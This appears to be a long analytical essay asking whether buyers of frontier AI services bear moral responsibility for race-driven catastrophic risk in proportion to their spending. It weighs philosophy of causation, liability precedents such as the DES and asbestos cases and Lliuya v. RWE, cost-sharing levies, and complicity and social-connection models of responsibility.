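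Baron and colleagues think that we can always explain differences in responsibility without degrees of causation. In an example from Sartorio, people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of one person's liquid reaches the water, but only a drop of another's does, because the rest evaporates. The first person is more to blame for the pollution because he caused more pollution, and we don't need to say he was also "more of a cause". When the harm can't be split, as with a killing, we can look at how careless each person was, how much planning each did, or how likely each act made the death.

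They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. They imagine that one author supplied the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Nobody can say who contributed most without first choosing a measure, and they argue that no way of combining the measures gives a stable ranking. A lab's customers pose the same problem. A bank may have paid the most, a start-up may have signed the contract that impressed investors, and a consultancy may have persuaded a hundred other firms to subscribe. The spending-share rule measures contribution by money, and that choice needs its own justification.

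In *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply to the sceptics by reviewing psychological experiments in which people rate how much one event caused another. They find that the ratings follow consistent patterns. For instance, if a player needs both a six on a die and heads on a coin to win a prize, and gets both, people rate the six as the stronger cause. Kaiserman's formula also gives the six the larger share, 75% against 25% for the heads. The ratings don't just express uncertainty, since some participants were completely confident that a cause was weak.

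Illari and colleagues also argue that science needs degrees of causation because most events have too many causes to list. A diabetic whose blood sugar dropped wants to know whether exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most, so they can adjust it next time. Several measures of contribution can be useful for this, even if they sometimes give different results.

This is a good defence of degrees of causation, but it does very little to support the spending-share rule. A bill must be based on one number, so whoever sets it can't try one measure and switch to another if the first doesn't work, as a patient can. Illari and colleagues also agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

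### Why a crowd doesn't dilute blame

Suppose ten people push a car off a cliff. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that each of them may be fully responsible, not just one-tenth responsible, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people take part. If it did, he pointed out, a wrongdoer could reduce his guilt by recruiting more people.

Kaiserman agrees that there is no fixed quantity of responsibility, but his account doesn't make all ten fully responsible in every case. If any one of them could have pushed the car over alone, each caused the fall outright. If it took any five, and all ten are equally strong, each contributed a fifth, and the ten contributions add up to 200%. If it took all ten, each contributed a tenth.

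Zimmerman would hold each of the ten pushers fully responsible even then. Every push depends on other conditions to have its effect, such as gravity or the lack of a wall, and he saw no reason why it should matter that some of those conditions are other people's actions. Kaiserman can reply that gravity is a background condition while the other nine pushes are causes. That matches how people normally talk, but the reply then depends heavily on where they draw the line between causes and background conditions.

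Both philosophers make a person's responsibility depend on that person's own connection to the outcome, but a spending share also depends on what others pay. If 600,000 subscribers each pay $100 to cover a lab's $60 million in expenses, each supplies 1/600,000 of its revenue. If only one subscriber pays $100 and the founder's inheritance covers the rest, that subscriber supplies all of the revenue, despite having done the same thing. Dividing each subscriber's payment by the lab's expenses instead of its revenue avoids this particular absurdity.

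Sharing responsibility by spending doesn't prevent dilution as more people buy. If a million subscribers pay $100 each and the project needs $60 million, any 600,000 of them pay just enough to fund it. By Kaiserman's formula, each subscriber contributes 1/600,000 within every such group. If another million people subscribe and the project still needs $60 million, that fraction stays the same, but each subscriber's share of the spending falls from one in a million to one in two million.

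A subscriber's responsibility can be tiny even if sharing it with other subscribers doesn't dilute it. It is small because $100 has very little effect and because most subscribers have no particular reason to expect a disaster. The number of subscribers matters only if it changes the effect of one payment or what a subscriber should have known.

Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, offers a version of this idea that suits risk. Roughly, he holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choice knowingly raised its chance. Suppose two people each have a 1% chance of deciding to shoot a victim, and they fire at the same moment. Before either decided, the chance that somebody would shoot him was 1.99%. Each decision raised it to 100%, so each shooter is responsible for an increase of about 98 percentage points. The two increases can total about 196 points because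 the account doesn't require adding them.

Vallentyne measures responsibility by how much a choice raises the chance of an outcome above what it was given the person's likely choices, however many others contribute. If renewing a contract makes catastrophe 0.001 percentage points more likely than not renewing, and the buyer was already 90% likely to renew, renewing raises the risk by only 0.0001 points above that starting level. On this measure, the buyer is a tenth as responsible as the effect of the payment suggests. Vallentyne softens this by also counting earlier choices, which can add up to a large responsibility even if each one was predictable.

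Many people feel that a crowd dilutes responsibility. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern thought that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 election result than for a 6–5 one. To measure a voter's responsibility, they count how many other votes would have to change before that voter's own vote became decisive, add one, and divide one by the total. Each winning voter gets 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in the 6–5 election. Each of the million subscribers would get 1/400,001, which would fall to 1/1,400,001 if another million joined. In experiments that Illari and colleagues describe, participants judged a cooking contest in which one high score was enough for a team to win. They gave each of three high scorers less credit for causing the win than they gave a lone high scorer.

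Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs offer another explanation of the feeling. If a thousand companies dump chemicals, dumping starts to look normal, and it is harder to behave well when nobody else does. That may be a partial excuse, but it comes from the difficulty of resisting a norm, not from dividing a total. An office worker who subscribes because all her colleagues do could use this excuse, but it would be less convincing from an executive who has studied the danger.

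### Equal payments and unequal knowledge

Suppose the executive and the clinic from the opening examples each pay $1 million to the same lab for the same model. The executive knows about the danger, while the clinic could not reasonably know that the lab is involved. Their spending shares are equal, and their causal contributions probably are too.

Kaiserman sets out the standard conditions for being morally responsible for a bad outcome: the person acted freely, the act was culpable with respect to that outcome, and the act caused it. He argues that the causal condition comes in degrees, as the others do. For example, someone who intends harm is more culpable than someone who merely expects it, who is more culpable than someone who ignores a risk. The clinic doesn't meet the culpability condition at all, so it has no moral responsibility for a catastrophe, however much it paid.

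A defender of the spending-share rule might leave out innocent buyers and divide the whole risk among the rest. Suppose half of a lab's revenue comes from buyers who know about the danger and half from buyers who are excusably ignorant. The executive, who knows, supplies 1% of the revenue and so bears 2% of the risk. Then the ignorant buyers learn about the danger from a newspaper and keep paying. They now count, so the executive's share drops to 1%. The executive's blame can't halve just because other buyers learned about the danger, so a measure of blame can't require the buyers' shares to add up to a fixed total.

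Ranking people's responsibility by how much money they lost can even put them in the wrong order. In an example from Baron and colleagues, two directors bankrupt a company. One loses a million dollars through mild carelessness that many directors get away with. The other loses a hundred thousand by taking out unauthorised loans and skipping basic checks. The first caused ten times as much of the loss, but the second was far more negligent, so a court that cared about negligence would find the second guiltier.

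Money is also an imperfect unit of contribution. Bernstein describes a weapon that launches when two soldiers each press a button. One presses normally and the other dances on top of hers. The dancer puts much more energy into the button but contributes no more to the launch. A customer who pays list price for what another gets at a discount may be in the dancer's position if the lab already has all the cash it can use. If the lab is short of money, the extra payment buys more chips and the comparison fails. A buyer's share of the funding therefore measures its contribution to the danger only as far as the danger depends on funding.

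### The lab's own decision

A payment isn't dangerous until people at the lab decide what to do with it. Under an old legal principle, a "free, deliberate and informed" act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. Suppose a man lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house, the wind puts it out, and a passing arsonist lights it again, killing the people inside. Under this principle, the first man did not cause the deaths, although nobody would have died if he hadn't left the bomb there. If a lab's decision to race also breaks the chain, buyers cause none of the risk and each buyer's share of responsibility is zero.

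The criminal law of accomplices goes to the other extreme. A person who knowingly helps with a crime is guilty of that crime, however small the help. Kaiserman cites a US case in which holding a thief's baby while he took cash from a register was enough to make someone guilty of theft. Kaiserman rejects both extremes. In his main example, a trader sells a gun to a man, knowing that he wants it to kill somebody, and he then does so. The killer caused the death, while the trader contributed to causing it and is partially responsible. Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with a separate crime of contributing to a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions.

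On this account, a person causes a harm that someone else carries out if they left that other person no reasonable alternative, and otherwise only contributes to it. Someone who threatens to kill a man unless he injures a third person has caused the injury, while someone who sells him a knife has only contributed to it. A customer who pays a lab is more like the knife seller, because the lab could save the money, spend it on safety or slow down. Most buyers are also much less culpable than the gun trader, who knew what her customer wanted to do.

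The people who launch a dangerous project with money they already have cause it outright, while the buyers who helped fund it contribute to it. The project also depends on the lab's willingness to go ahead, which accounts for part of the total in any group of causes that includes the buyers' payments. The buyers' shares of that total therefore add up to less than 100%, even before counting the investors. The buyers' contribution also doesn't reduce the lab's responsibility, just as a trader who sells a killer a gun doesn't make the killer less guilty.

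A payment could contribute to a catastrophe even if nobody can prove that it mattered, though buyers might object to this. In *State v. Tally*, an Alabama case from 1894, four brothers set out to kill a man, and Tally stopped a telegraph operator from delivering a warning. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the man, but the court held Tally responsible as an accomplice because it was enough that he had deprived the victim of "a single chance of life". By the same reasoning, a payment that left the world less time for safety work could be a contribution even if the catastrophe might have happened anyway.

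But the help has to contribute to the crime. If the killer loses the gun on the way home and uses a knife instead, Kaiserman holds that the trader didn't help him kill. Money is harder to trace than a gun. If a lab has $130 billion in the bank and spends $10 billion on the model that causes a disaster, nobody can tell whose dollars paid for the model. Treating every dollar as equally likely to have gone into it seems fair, and gives each payer a share in proportion to what it put in. This may be the best argument for dividing responsibility by spending, though it applies to investors' dollars as much as customers'.

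Labs often reply that competition leaves them no choice. On Kaiserman's account, that excuse would move responsibility towards whoever left them no choice. No single customer could do that, but all customers together might, if they always abandoned a lab that fell slightly behind. Losing customers is still very different from facing a gunman. In one of the old rulings Kaiserman collects, the test was whether a person acted as anyone "of ordinary prudence" would have done. A company that risked millions of lives to protect its market share would probably fail that test.

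## How courts and levies divide harms and their costs

Courts have to divide damages even though philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Strassfeld (1992), in *Causal Comparisons*, counted at least sixteen US states where juries do this partly or wholly by comparing how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm. Many lawyers consider such comparisons meaningless when each cause was necessary. Strassfeld disagrees, but thinks "rough justice" may be the best anyone can hope for. Under a model law that some of these states follow, juries weigh the nature of each party's conduct as well as its causal role, so a mildly careless company can owe less than a reckless one that contributed equally to the harm.

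In a few cases, judges have divided damages by each defendant's share of sales or of the exposure to a danger. This comes closer to the spending-share rule, but the judges made producers and employers pay, never customers.

### Drug makers nobody could tell apart

American companies sold the drug DES to pregnant women until 1971 to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in their daughters, but only after ten years or more. By then most daughters could not find out who had made the pills their mothers took, because about 200 companies had used the same formula and pharmacists had handed out whichever brand was in stock. A victim normally has to prove whose product injured her, so most of the daughters' lawsuits failed.

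In an older California case, one of two careless hunters shot a man in the eye. Nobody could show which of them had hit him, so each hunter had to prove his innocence or pay for the whole injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply that rule to five of 200 drug companies, because quite possibly none of the five had made the pills in question. Instead, the court used each company's sales to measure the likelihood that it had made them. If the companies in court had together sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

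Suppose a hundred daughters each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company sold 10% of the DES. Its pills probably injured about ten of the daughters, but nobody knows which ten. If the company pays $100,000 in every case, it pays $10 million in all, which is about the harm it did. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company would have to pay for injuries it very probably had nothing to do with. The majority's reasoning works best when there are many cases, because the errors can then cancel out, which they couldn't do with a single AI catastrophe.

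Sales were a good stand-in for harm because every company's pills were equally dangerous. Similarly, once a lab has received its customers' dollars, they are interchangeable with each other, but not with dollars paid to a more or less reckless lab.

Nine years later the New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Facing nearly 500 pending DES cases, it divided damages by each company's share of national sales, although it accepted that these amounts would not match the injuries each company had caused in New York. The shares were meant to reflect each company's "over-all culpability", measured by the risk it had created for the public at large. A company therefore had to pay even if it could prove that a particular mother had taken another company's pills. The judges considered it a windfall for a company to escape liability just because its pills had a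 recognizable shape.

This is probably the closest any court has come to the spending-share rule, since the court uses a company's share of sales to estimate its share of the risk and treats the result as a measure of culpability. But the companies had all marketed the same drug for the same use, and their conduct was otherwise so similar that the court could rank them by sales. Buyers of AI range from a clinic that has never heard of the lab to an executive who knows the danger, so spending is a much weaker measure of their relative culpability.

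Other states divided the damages differently. Suppose a daughter with a $1 million loss sues three companies that sold 50%, 20% and 10% of the DES, and the companies that sold the rest have closed. In New York, the three pay $500,000, $200,000 and $100,000, and she goes without the last $200,000. Washington's courts presume that the companies in court had equal shares, but let each one prove that its own was smaller. If only the smallest company has the records to do so, it pays $100,000 and the other two split the rest, paying $450,000 each. In Wisconsin, the jury judges how much risk each company created for the victim, and market share is one of the things it considers. The New York judges called Wisconsin's approach the most refined but feared that it would be unworkable in hundreds of cases. They divided damages by national sales "for essentially practical reasons", and stressed that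 DES was "a singular case".

None of these courts considered charging the people who had paid for DES. Most of those people were the victims' parents, so dividing the costs among customers would have made the injured families pay. Pharmacies also fared better than manufacturers. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that a pharmacy that had sold DES was not liable if it had not been careless.

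### Dividing the risk of a disease

Asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. A single exposure probably triggers the disease, but longer exposure makes it more likely. When several employers have exposed a worker to asbestos, doctors can't tell whose dust caused the disease. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let such workers sue any of those employers. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), it had to decide whether each employer owed the full damages or only a part.

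Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer was liable for creating a risk, the risk was the damage it had done. Although the disease can't be divided, "chances are infinitely divisible". Someone who buys a book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one ticket, and their chances are separate. Each employer should therefore pay in proportion to its share of the total risk.

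The ruling mattered most when some employers had gone bankrupt. Two insolvent companies were responsible for 83.22% of the time that Mr Patterson, one of the workers in the case, was exposed to asbestos. If his family's claim were worth £100,000, the two solvent employers would owe £16,780 between them under the new rule, and the family would lose the rest. Under the ordinary rule for an injury that can't be divided, the family could collect the full £100,000 from either solvent employer.

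As the UK Supreme Court later recounted, Parliament responded less than three months after the ruling with the Compensation Act 2006, which made every responsible employer liable in full for mesothelioma. An employer that pays can try to recover part of the money from the others, so employers instead of victims now bear the risk that another employer is bankrupt. Proportional liability still applies in English law to some other diseases.

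Proportional liability would benefit buyers of AI in the same way that it benefited the solvent employers. If a lab caused $1 billion of damage and the law divided it among customers by spending, a customer with 0.02% of the spending would owe $200,000, whereas under full liability victims could pursue it for the entire $1 billion. But under the proportional rule, victims would not recover the shares of customers that had closed or couldn't pay.

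*Barker* also set conditions that race risk may not meet. Workers could claim only if they had developed the disease, not for exposure alone. The possible causes also had to work in the same way, and Lord Hoffmann would not have extended the rule to a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. The trial judge compared asbestos exposure to spinning a roulette wheel, where each spin adds its own chance of a given number. In an AI race, however, one lab's spending can make the other labs hurry, which changes how much risk everyone's spending adds.

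### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake filling with water from melting glaciers. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that has never operated power plants near his home. By the time of the judgment, RWE accounted for about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. Lliuya asked the company to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property from a flood, or roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. That implies a total cost of about €4.5 million.

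The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim in May 2025, but rejected most of RWE's arguments. RWE had argued that its emissions were too small a part of the total to matter, but the judges said they had to compare its contribution with those of other contributors, and RWE was one of the largest emitters in the world. The legality of RWE's power plants made no difference either, because German law protects owners from harm to their property even when the activity that causes it is lawful. A government permit for a power plant doesn't oblige someone in Peru to accept a flood. The judges thought a company of RWE's size could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s.

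In principle, a large emitter might have to help pay for protection before any damage happens, in proportion to its share of emissions. This is unusual. It is also closer than *Barker* to what the spending-share rule needs, because the danger to Lliuya's house was in the future.

Lliuya lost because the flood risk to his house was too small. The court's experts put the chance of floodwater reaching it in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be only a few centimetres deep. His own experts wanted to multiply that probability by two to four to account for warming's effect on the mountainside, but the judges thought the risk would still be too small. They never had to decide how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting, as Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) points out. Their views on liability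 were also unnecessary to the result and don't bind other courts, according to Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025). RWE (2025) warned that holding German companies liable for global climate change would have "unforeseeable consequences" for German industry.

RWE also argued that the court's reasoning would let anyone sue any ordinary citizen for their emissions. The presiding judge disagreed, because one person's contribution is too small to create liability. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reproduces this part of the court's press release.

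A similar threshold for AI would spare individual subscribers. Anthropic's 40 million small customers together pay about $9.2 billion a year, about a quarter of its revenue in the year to September 2026. If none of them contributed enough to be liable, nobody would be responsible for that quarter of the spending. The spending-share rule avoids this by assigning each customer a share, though one too small to be worth enforcing in court.

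### Tracing heat damage to one producer

Lliuya's lawyers used RWE's share of emissions because they had no direct way to measure what RWE alone had done to the glacier. Climate scientists are now trying to measure such effects. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic damage individual fossil fuel companies have caused through extreme heat.

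A study of 111 companies first ran a simple climate model with all of the world's emissions, then again without those of one company. Chevron's emissions made the world about 0.025°C warmer in 2020, out of total warming of more than 1°C. The study used more detailed models to translate that difference into hotter heatwaves in each region, measured by the five hottest days of the year. It then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the income each region had lost. It attributed between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from 1991 to 2020 to Chevron. The central estimate for all 111 companies was $28 trillion.

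This method estimates the difference a company made, whereas a market share only divides a total. The two can give different results because heat damage doesn't rise in a straight line with emissions. Callahan and Mankin note that a tonne of emissions can do different amounts of harm at different times, and that a company's share of warming may not equal its share of a particular injury.

The Chevron estimate includes emissions from burning the fuel the company sold, so it counts a driver's exhaust as Chevron's. It also assumes that if Chevron had not sold its oil, no other company would have replaced it. If rivals would have replaced half of it, Chevron's existence made much less difference than the estimate suggests. The same problem arises when another customer takes the computing power that a departing AI buyer gives up.

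Doing this for AI would require a trustworthy model of the race with and without one lab. Gan's model compares a race between two labs with a race between three, but its numbers only describe a scenario. The upper estimate for Chevron is less than five times the lower one, while estimates of AI risk differ by a much larger factor.

### Paying into a pot

Governments can also share a cost without deciding who caused what. The United States has a fund for cleaning up oil spills, financed largely by a charge on each barrel of oil that refineries receive or companies import as fuel. In 2025 the charge was 9 cents a barrel for every company, including those that had never spilled oil. The law authorised the charge until the end of that year. When a tanker spills oil and its owner can't or won't pay, the fund covers the clean-up and then tries to recover the money from the owner.

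A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the charge comes to about a fifth of a cent per gallon. Refiners can pass it on to drivers, who pay in proportion to how much fuel they buy. Few drivers know the charge exists, and nobody takes it as a judgement on their character.

Nuclear operators share the costs of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, the operator of a large nuclear plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors would divide the other $4.5 billion, at roughly $47 million per reactor. An operator with a perfect safety record pays as much per reactor as one with a poor record. Friedman's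 proposal for AI labs has a similar structure but would charge riskier labs more.

The nuclear pool could pay out about $16 billion. A pool of the same size would cover about a thousandth of the $16 trillion that Friedman uses as a benchmark for an AI catastrophe.

Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws in 2024 to make fossil fuel companies help pay for storm drains, sea walls and other ways of adapting to climate change. The laws apply to companies whose products account for more than a billion tonnes of emissions, counted from 1995 in Vermont and 2000 in New York. Neither state has to prove that a company broke any rule. New York wants $75 billion over 25 years and divides it in proportion to emissions, so a company with 2% of the counted emissions would owe $1.5 billion. The US government sued both states in May 2025 to block the laws, and federal courts were still considering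 challenges to them at the start of 2026.

The superfund laws charge companies based on decades of past sales, while the oil charge collects money as sales happen. Companies have more reason to complain about the superfund laws, because they can no longer raise the price of petrol they sold in 1998.

### Why the bill goes to producers

All of these rules charge producers or employers first, even when millions of customers took part. In June 2026, a Paris court likewise ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026).

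The *Sindell* majority argued that making manufacturers pay encourages safety, because they are in the best position to discover defects in their products and warn people about them. It added that a company can insure against the cost and spread it across the public, while an injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Justice Richardson objected that this second argument seemed to make people liable for being rich.

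Charging producers is also much cheaper than charging customers. A government can audit a dozen frontier labs, but billing 40 million customers would use up much of the money it collects and require it to trace payments through resellers.

Customers still pay in the end if producers raise their prices. If a government charges a lab 1% of its revenue and the lab adds exactly 1% to every bill, each customer pays in proportion to its spending, and nobody has to calculate the shares. A lab in a price war might absorb some of the charge instead, and its shareholders would pay that part.

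The oil charge is the best legal precedent for sharing AI costs by spending, but it divides the cost of a harm without assigning guilt for it. A driver who pays the charge contributes to a clean-up fund, and it would be odd to infer that a driver who buys twice as much petrol is twice as guilty of the next oil spill.

### A charge on each dollar of AI spending

A levy for AI safety could work like the oil charge. Suppose a government collects 1% of what labs earn from AI and spends the money on safety research, independent testing of models and better security. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's autumn 2026 rates of revenue, it would collect:

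$151 billion × 1% = $1.51 billion a year

That is about 23 times the midpoint of Dickens's range for current spending on AI safety work. If the lab passed on the whole charge, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay an extra 20 cents a month, and a software company that spends $20 million a year would pay an extra $200,000 a year.

The government would have to base the rate on how much safety work it wants. If it wanted $500 million a year, the rate would be about 0.33%. Dickens's midpoints imply that offsetting all the harm would cost $3.6 billion, which would require a rate of 2.4%. Neither calculation requires estimating the probability of catastrophe, although anyone who thinks that probability is close to zero will object to paying even 0.33%.

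Many of the accounting problems with spending shares become less serious under a levy. If a coding company pays Anthropic $550 million, a 1% levy collects $5.5 million from Anthropic, and the government doesn't need to know which programmers used the models. A customer with a 20% discount pays 20% less, which is normal for a tax but would be a strange way to measure guilt. With a fixed rate, a customer's bill doesn't depend on what anyone else spends. If the government set a fixed budget and divided it in proportion to spending, each customer's bill would shrink as new customers arrived.

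The levy has other problems. Google could report less AI revenue by bundling its models with email and cloud storage. A lab that gives its models away would pay little, even if it greatly worried its rivals. The government would also need to charge customers of foreign labs, perhaps by collecting from whoever imports the service, as it does for fuel.

### Sharing the burden without sharing the blame

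Spending is a better basis for dividing a safety budget than for dividing blame, because the budget is a fixed sum. The clinic and the executive from the opening examples can pay the same 1% without anyone claiming they are equally to blame. Errors in the shares also matter less. If a fairer formula would have charged the software company $150,000 instead of $200,000, the company has overpaid by 0.25% of its AI bill, which is a smaller wrong than overstating someone's responsibility for a mass killing by a third.

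The levy could still do harm if people treated it as permission to continue. A customer who has paid it may feel no further responsibility, much like someone who offsets a subscription with a donation. A lab could print "includes AI safety contribution" on its invoices and carry on racing. The levy might make the race more respectable while slowing it very little, since few customers would cancel over a 1% price rise.

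Lawmakers can prevent the legal version of this problem by keeping labs fully liable. The US oil spill fund pursues owners who spill oil, and RWE's government permits did not protect it in Hamm. The Price-Anderson Act is more like a real licence, because nuclear operators owe nothing beyond the pool and Congress would have to decide whether to help any victims still uncompensated. But keeping labs liable wouldn't stop customers from feeling they had done their part.

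The levy could also give safety researchers a financial reason to prefer that labs grow fast, even if they were trying to reduce the danger that growth creates. If labs slowed down and their revenue halved, a fund that collected $1.51 billion would receive only $755 million. The government could weaken this incentive, but not remove it, by guaranteeing the fund's budget for several years and using the levy to repay itself.

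Under a flat levy, a customer of the most careful lab would also pay the same 1% as a customer of the most reckless. The government could instead vary the rate by lab. Suppose a careful lab earns $100 billion a year and a reckless one earns $50 billion. Rates of 0.5% and 2% would raise the same $1.5 billion as a flat 1%. A customer who spends $1 million would then pay $5,000 at the careful lab or $20,000 at the reckless one.

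That difference is probably too small to make many customers switch, though it would give the reckless lab a reason to improve its rating. But someone would have to rate the labs, and the race models differ on whether it is safer to strengthen a leader or hold it back. If the raters mistook the more dangerous lab for the safer one, the levy would reward customers for choosing it.

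## Control, fault, benefit and leverage as other measures

A 1% levy applies equally to customers who urge a lab to slow down and those who urge it to speed up. That is acceptable in a tax, but judging these customers, or working out what each should do next, requires knowing more than what they paid. Other ways of assigning responsibility consider what people can change, what they know, what they gain and what they can afford.

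### A duty to change the system

In the 1990s, campaigners began asking shoppers in rich countries to take responsibility for conditions in the sweatshops that made their clothes. Many shoppers thought this absurd, because the factory owners were mistreating the workers. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) agreed that the shoppers were not to blame but thought they still had some responsibility.

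Young contrasted two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, responsibility belongs to the people whose voluntary acts caused a harm, and identifying them absolves everyone else. This model suits cases such as a manager breaking labour law. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help keep an unjust system going shares a duty to change it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. People can carry out that duty only by acting together, since one shopper who stops buying doesn't improve anybody's working conditions.

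One of Young's examples was the American department store J.C. Penney. It bought clothes through an importer, which ordered from a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which used many small factories, and these sent work out to people sewing at home. The store had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young concluded that nobody could trace particular harms to particular participants, so there was no point in seeking redress from them "in proportion to their contribution". Money is easier to trace in AI, where there may be only one reseller between a buyer and a lab, but tracing a payment doesn't establish what it changed.

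Responsibility still comes in degrees on this model. The Carnegie Council's report of a talk by Young lists four considerations that help people decide how much to do. Power is the capacity to influence the system. A government department has it if it can refuse to sign a contract without independent safety tests. Privilege is an advantage someone gets from the system, and it often brings some ability to change it. A profitable law firm could switch to a less capable AI model more easily than a short-staffed clinic could. Interest is what someone stands to gain from change, so Young thought that sweatshop workers shared the responsibility to resist. Collective ability comes from belonging to a group that can already organise people, such as a doctors' union or a church.

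Spending is at most a clue to the first two. Judging by interest may even assign responsibility to people who have never paid for AI, because everyone who might die in an AI catastrophe has an interest in preventing it. A spending share of zero seems right as a measure of their blame, but not of their duty to act.

Young also had a practical reason to avoid assigning blame. She observed that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, or for an excuse. A software company told it was 0.061% responsible for a possible catastrophe would probably dispute the total used to calculate its share.

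The model's weakness is that it sets no standard for when someone has done enough. Young did not weight the four considerations and left people much discretion, so a law firm that signs one open letter can claim to have done its part. The model also covers only people who take part in the system. A retired engineer who has never used AI but has evidence of a lab's safety failures seems to have a duty to come forward too.

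### How much blame a helper deserves

Young set blame aside, but some buyers may deserve it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to judge people who contribute to a wrong that somebody else commits. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

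Badness is how wrong the main act is. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Suppose that badness, responsibility and shared purpose each run from 0 to 1, and that racing recklessly has a badness of 1. The clinic from the opening examples could not have known which lab it was funding, so its responsibility is 0, and both halves of the formula are 0 however much it pays. If the executive acted freely and knew everything, and the payment's contribution was 0.001, the blame is 0.001. If the executive also half shared the lab's determination to win no matter what (a shared purpose of 0.5), the same payment carries a blame of 0.501, about five hundred times as much.

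That jump is partly an artefact of the scales, because the formula doesn't specify how much sharing a purpose should count relative to contributing money. The formula is better at showing how the factors interact than at producing a score. It multiplies by responsibility, so someone who bears none scores zero whatever the other factors are. Shared purpose is added separately, so making only a small contribution doesn't excuse someone who shares the purpose.

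Money affects only part of the contribution factor. Lepora and Goodin also consider how close the help was to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, and whether the helper took part in the planning. They distinguish essential contributions, which are necessary for the wrong in every similar situation, from potentially essential ones, which are necessary in only some of the ways events could have gone. For example, a backup assassin's contribution is potentially essential even if the first assassin's shot kills the target.

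In the earlier example of a project that needs $60 million, the bank's money is essential. The hospital group's and the university's are potentially essential, because each would be necessary if the other dropped out. If the project needs only $25 million, Lepora and Goodin would not count the university's payment as complicity. *Complicity and causality* argues for the stricter view that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making some difference to it.

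All of this assumes that the lab is doing something wrong. Someone who agrees with LeCun that faster development creates no serious danger would put the badness factor close to zero. A buyer can also be complicit and still be right to pay. An aid agency that gives supplies to a warlord because people would otherwise starve is choosing the lesser evil, but Lepora and Goodin think the agency should admit that its choice is still an evil. A hospital that uses a reckless lab's model to catch cancers earlier might likewise say that it is choosing the lesser evil.

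### Causing, contributing and being linked

Companies already have an international standard for harms in their supply chains. The United Nations adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They divide companies' involvement in a harm into three kinds, which the table illustrates with cases based on examples in the official guide to the principles:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
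|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A factory exposes its workers to dangerous conditions without safety equipment | Stop, and help to put things right |
| Contributes to it | A retailer changes an order at the last minute but keeps the deadline, pushing its supplier to break labour rules | Stop its own part, use its leverage over the rest, and help to put things right |
| Is directly linked to it | A supplier passes embroidery to child workers, against the terms of its contract | Use its leverage, with no duty to repair the harm |

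The last two retailers might spend the same amount, but only one of them put pressure on its supplier.

Fourteen of the principles set out companies' responsibilities, and none contains a percentage. The responsibility to respect human rights applies "fully and equally to all business enterprises", although a small firm can use simpler procedures than a large one. Brooksbank (2015) reports in *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors* that John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, held that they cover even investors with small stakes. The lawyers and consultants at Debevoise and Enodo (2017) come closest to a proportional rule, reading the principles as requiring companies that contribute to a harm to remedy it "to the extent of their contribution". Applying that rule would require a measure of contribution, which it doesn't supply.

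Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. The United Nations' official guide lists seven possible sources of it. One is the spending share, meaning the proportion of the other party's business that the company represents. Others include the terms of the contract, the damage to the other party's reputation if the company leaves, and the company's ability to bring in other firms or persuade a government to act. The UN guide therefore treats the spending share as a possible source of influence rather than a measure of guilt.

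A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for example by working with other customers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, weighing any harm that leaving would do. The decision is harder if the relationship is "crucial", meaning that the product is essential and has no reasonable alternative source. Several labs sell models of similar quality, so few buyers could call any one lab crucial. But a buyer who moves from one racing lab to another is still funding the race. For a company that needs the most capable models, the racing labs may be crucial as a group.

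The severity of a harm matters more than the size of the company. The UN judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A company with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a war zone needs precautions that match the abuses there rather than its turnover. Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three counts, so a buyer could not excuse itself by saying it spent little.

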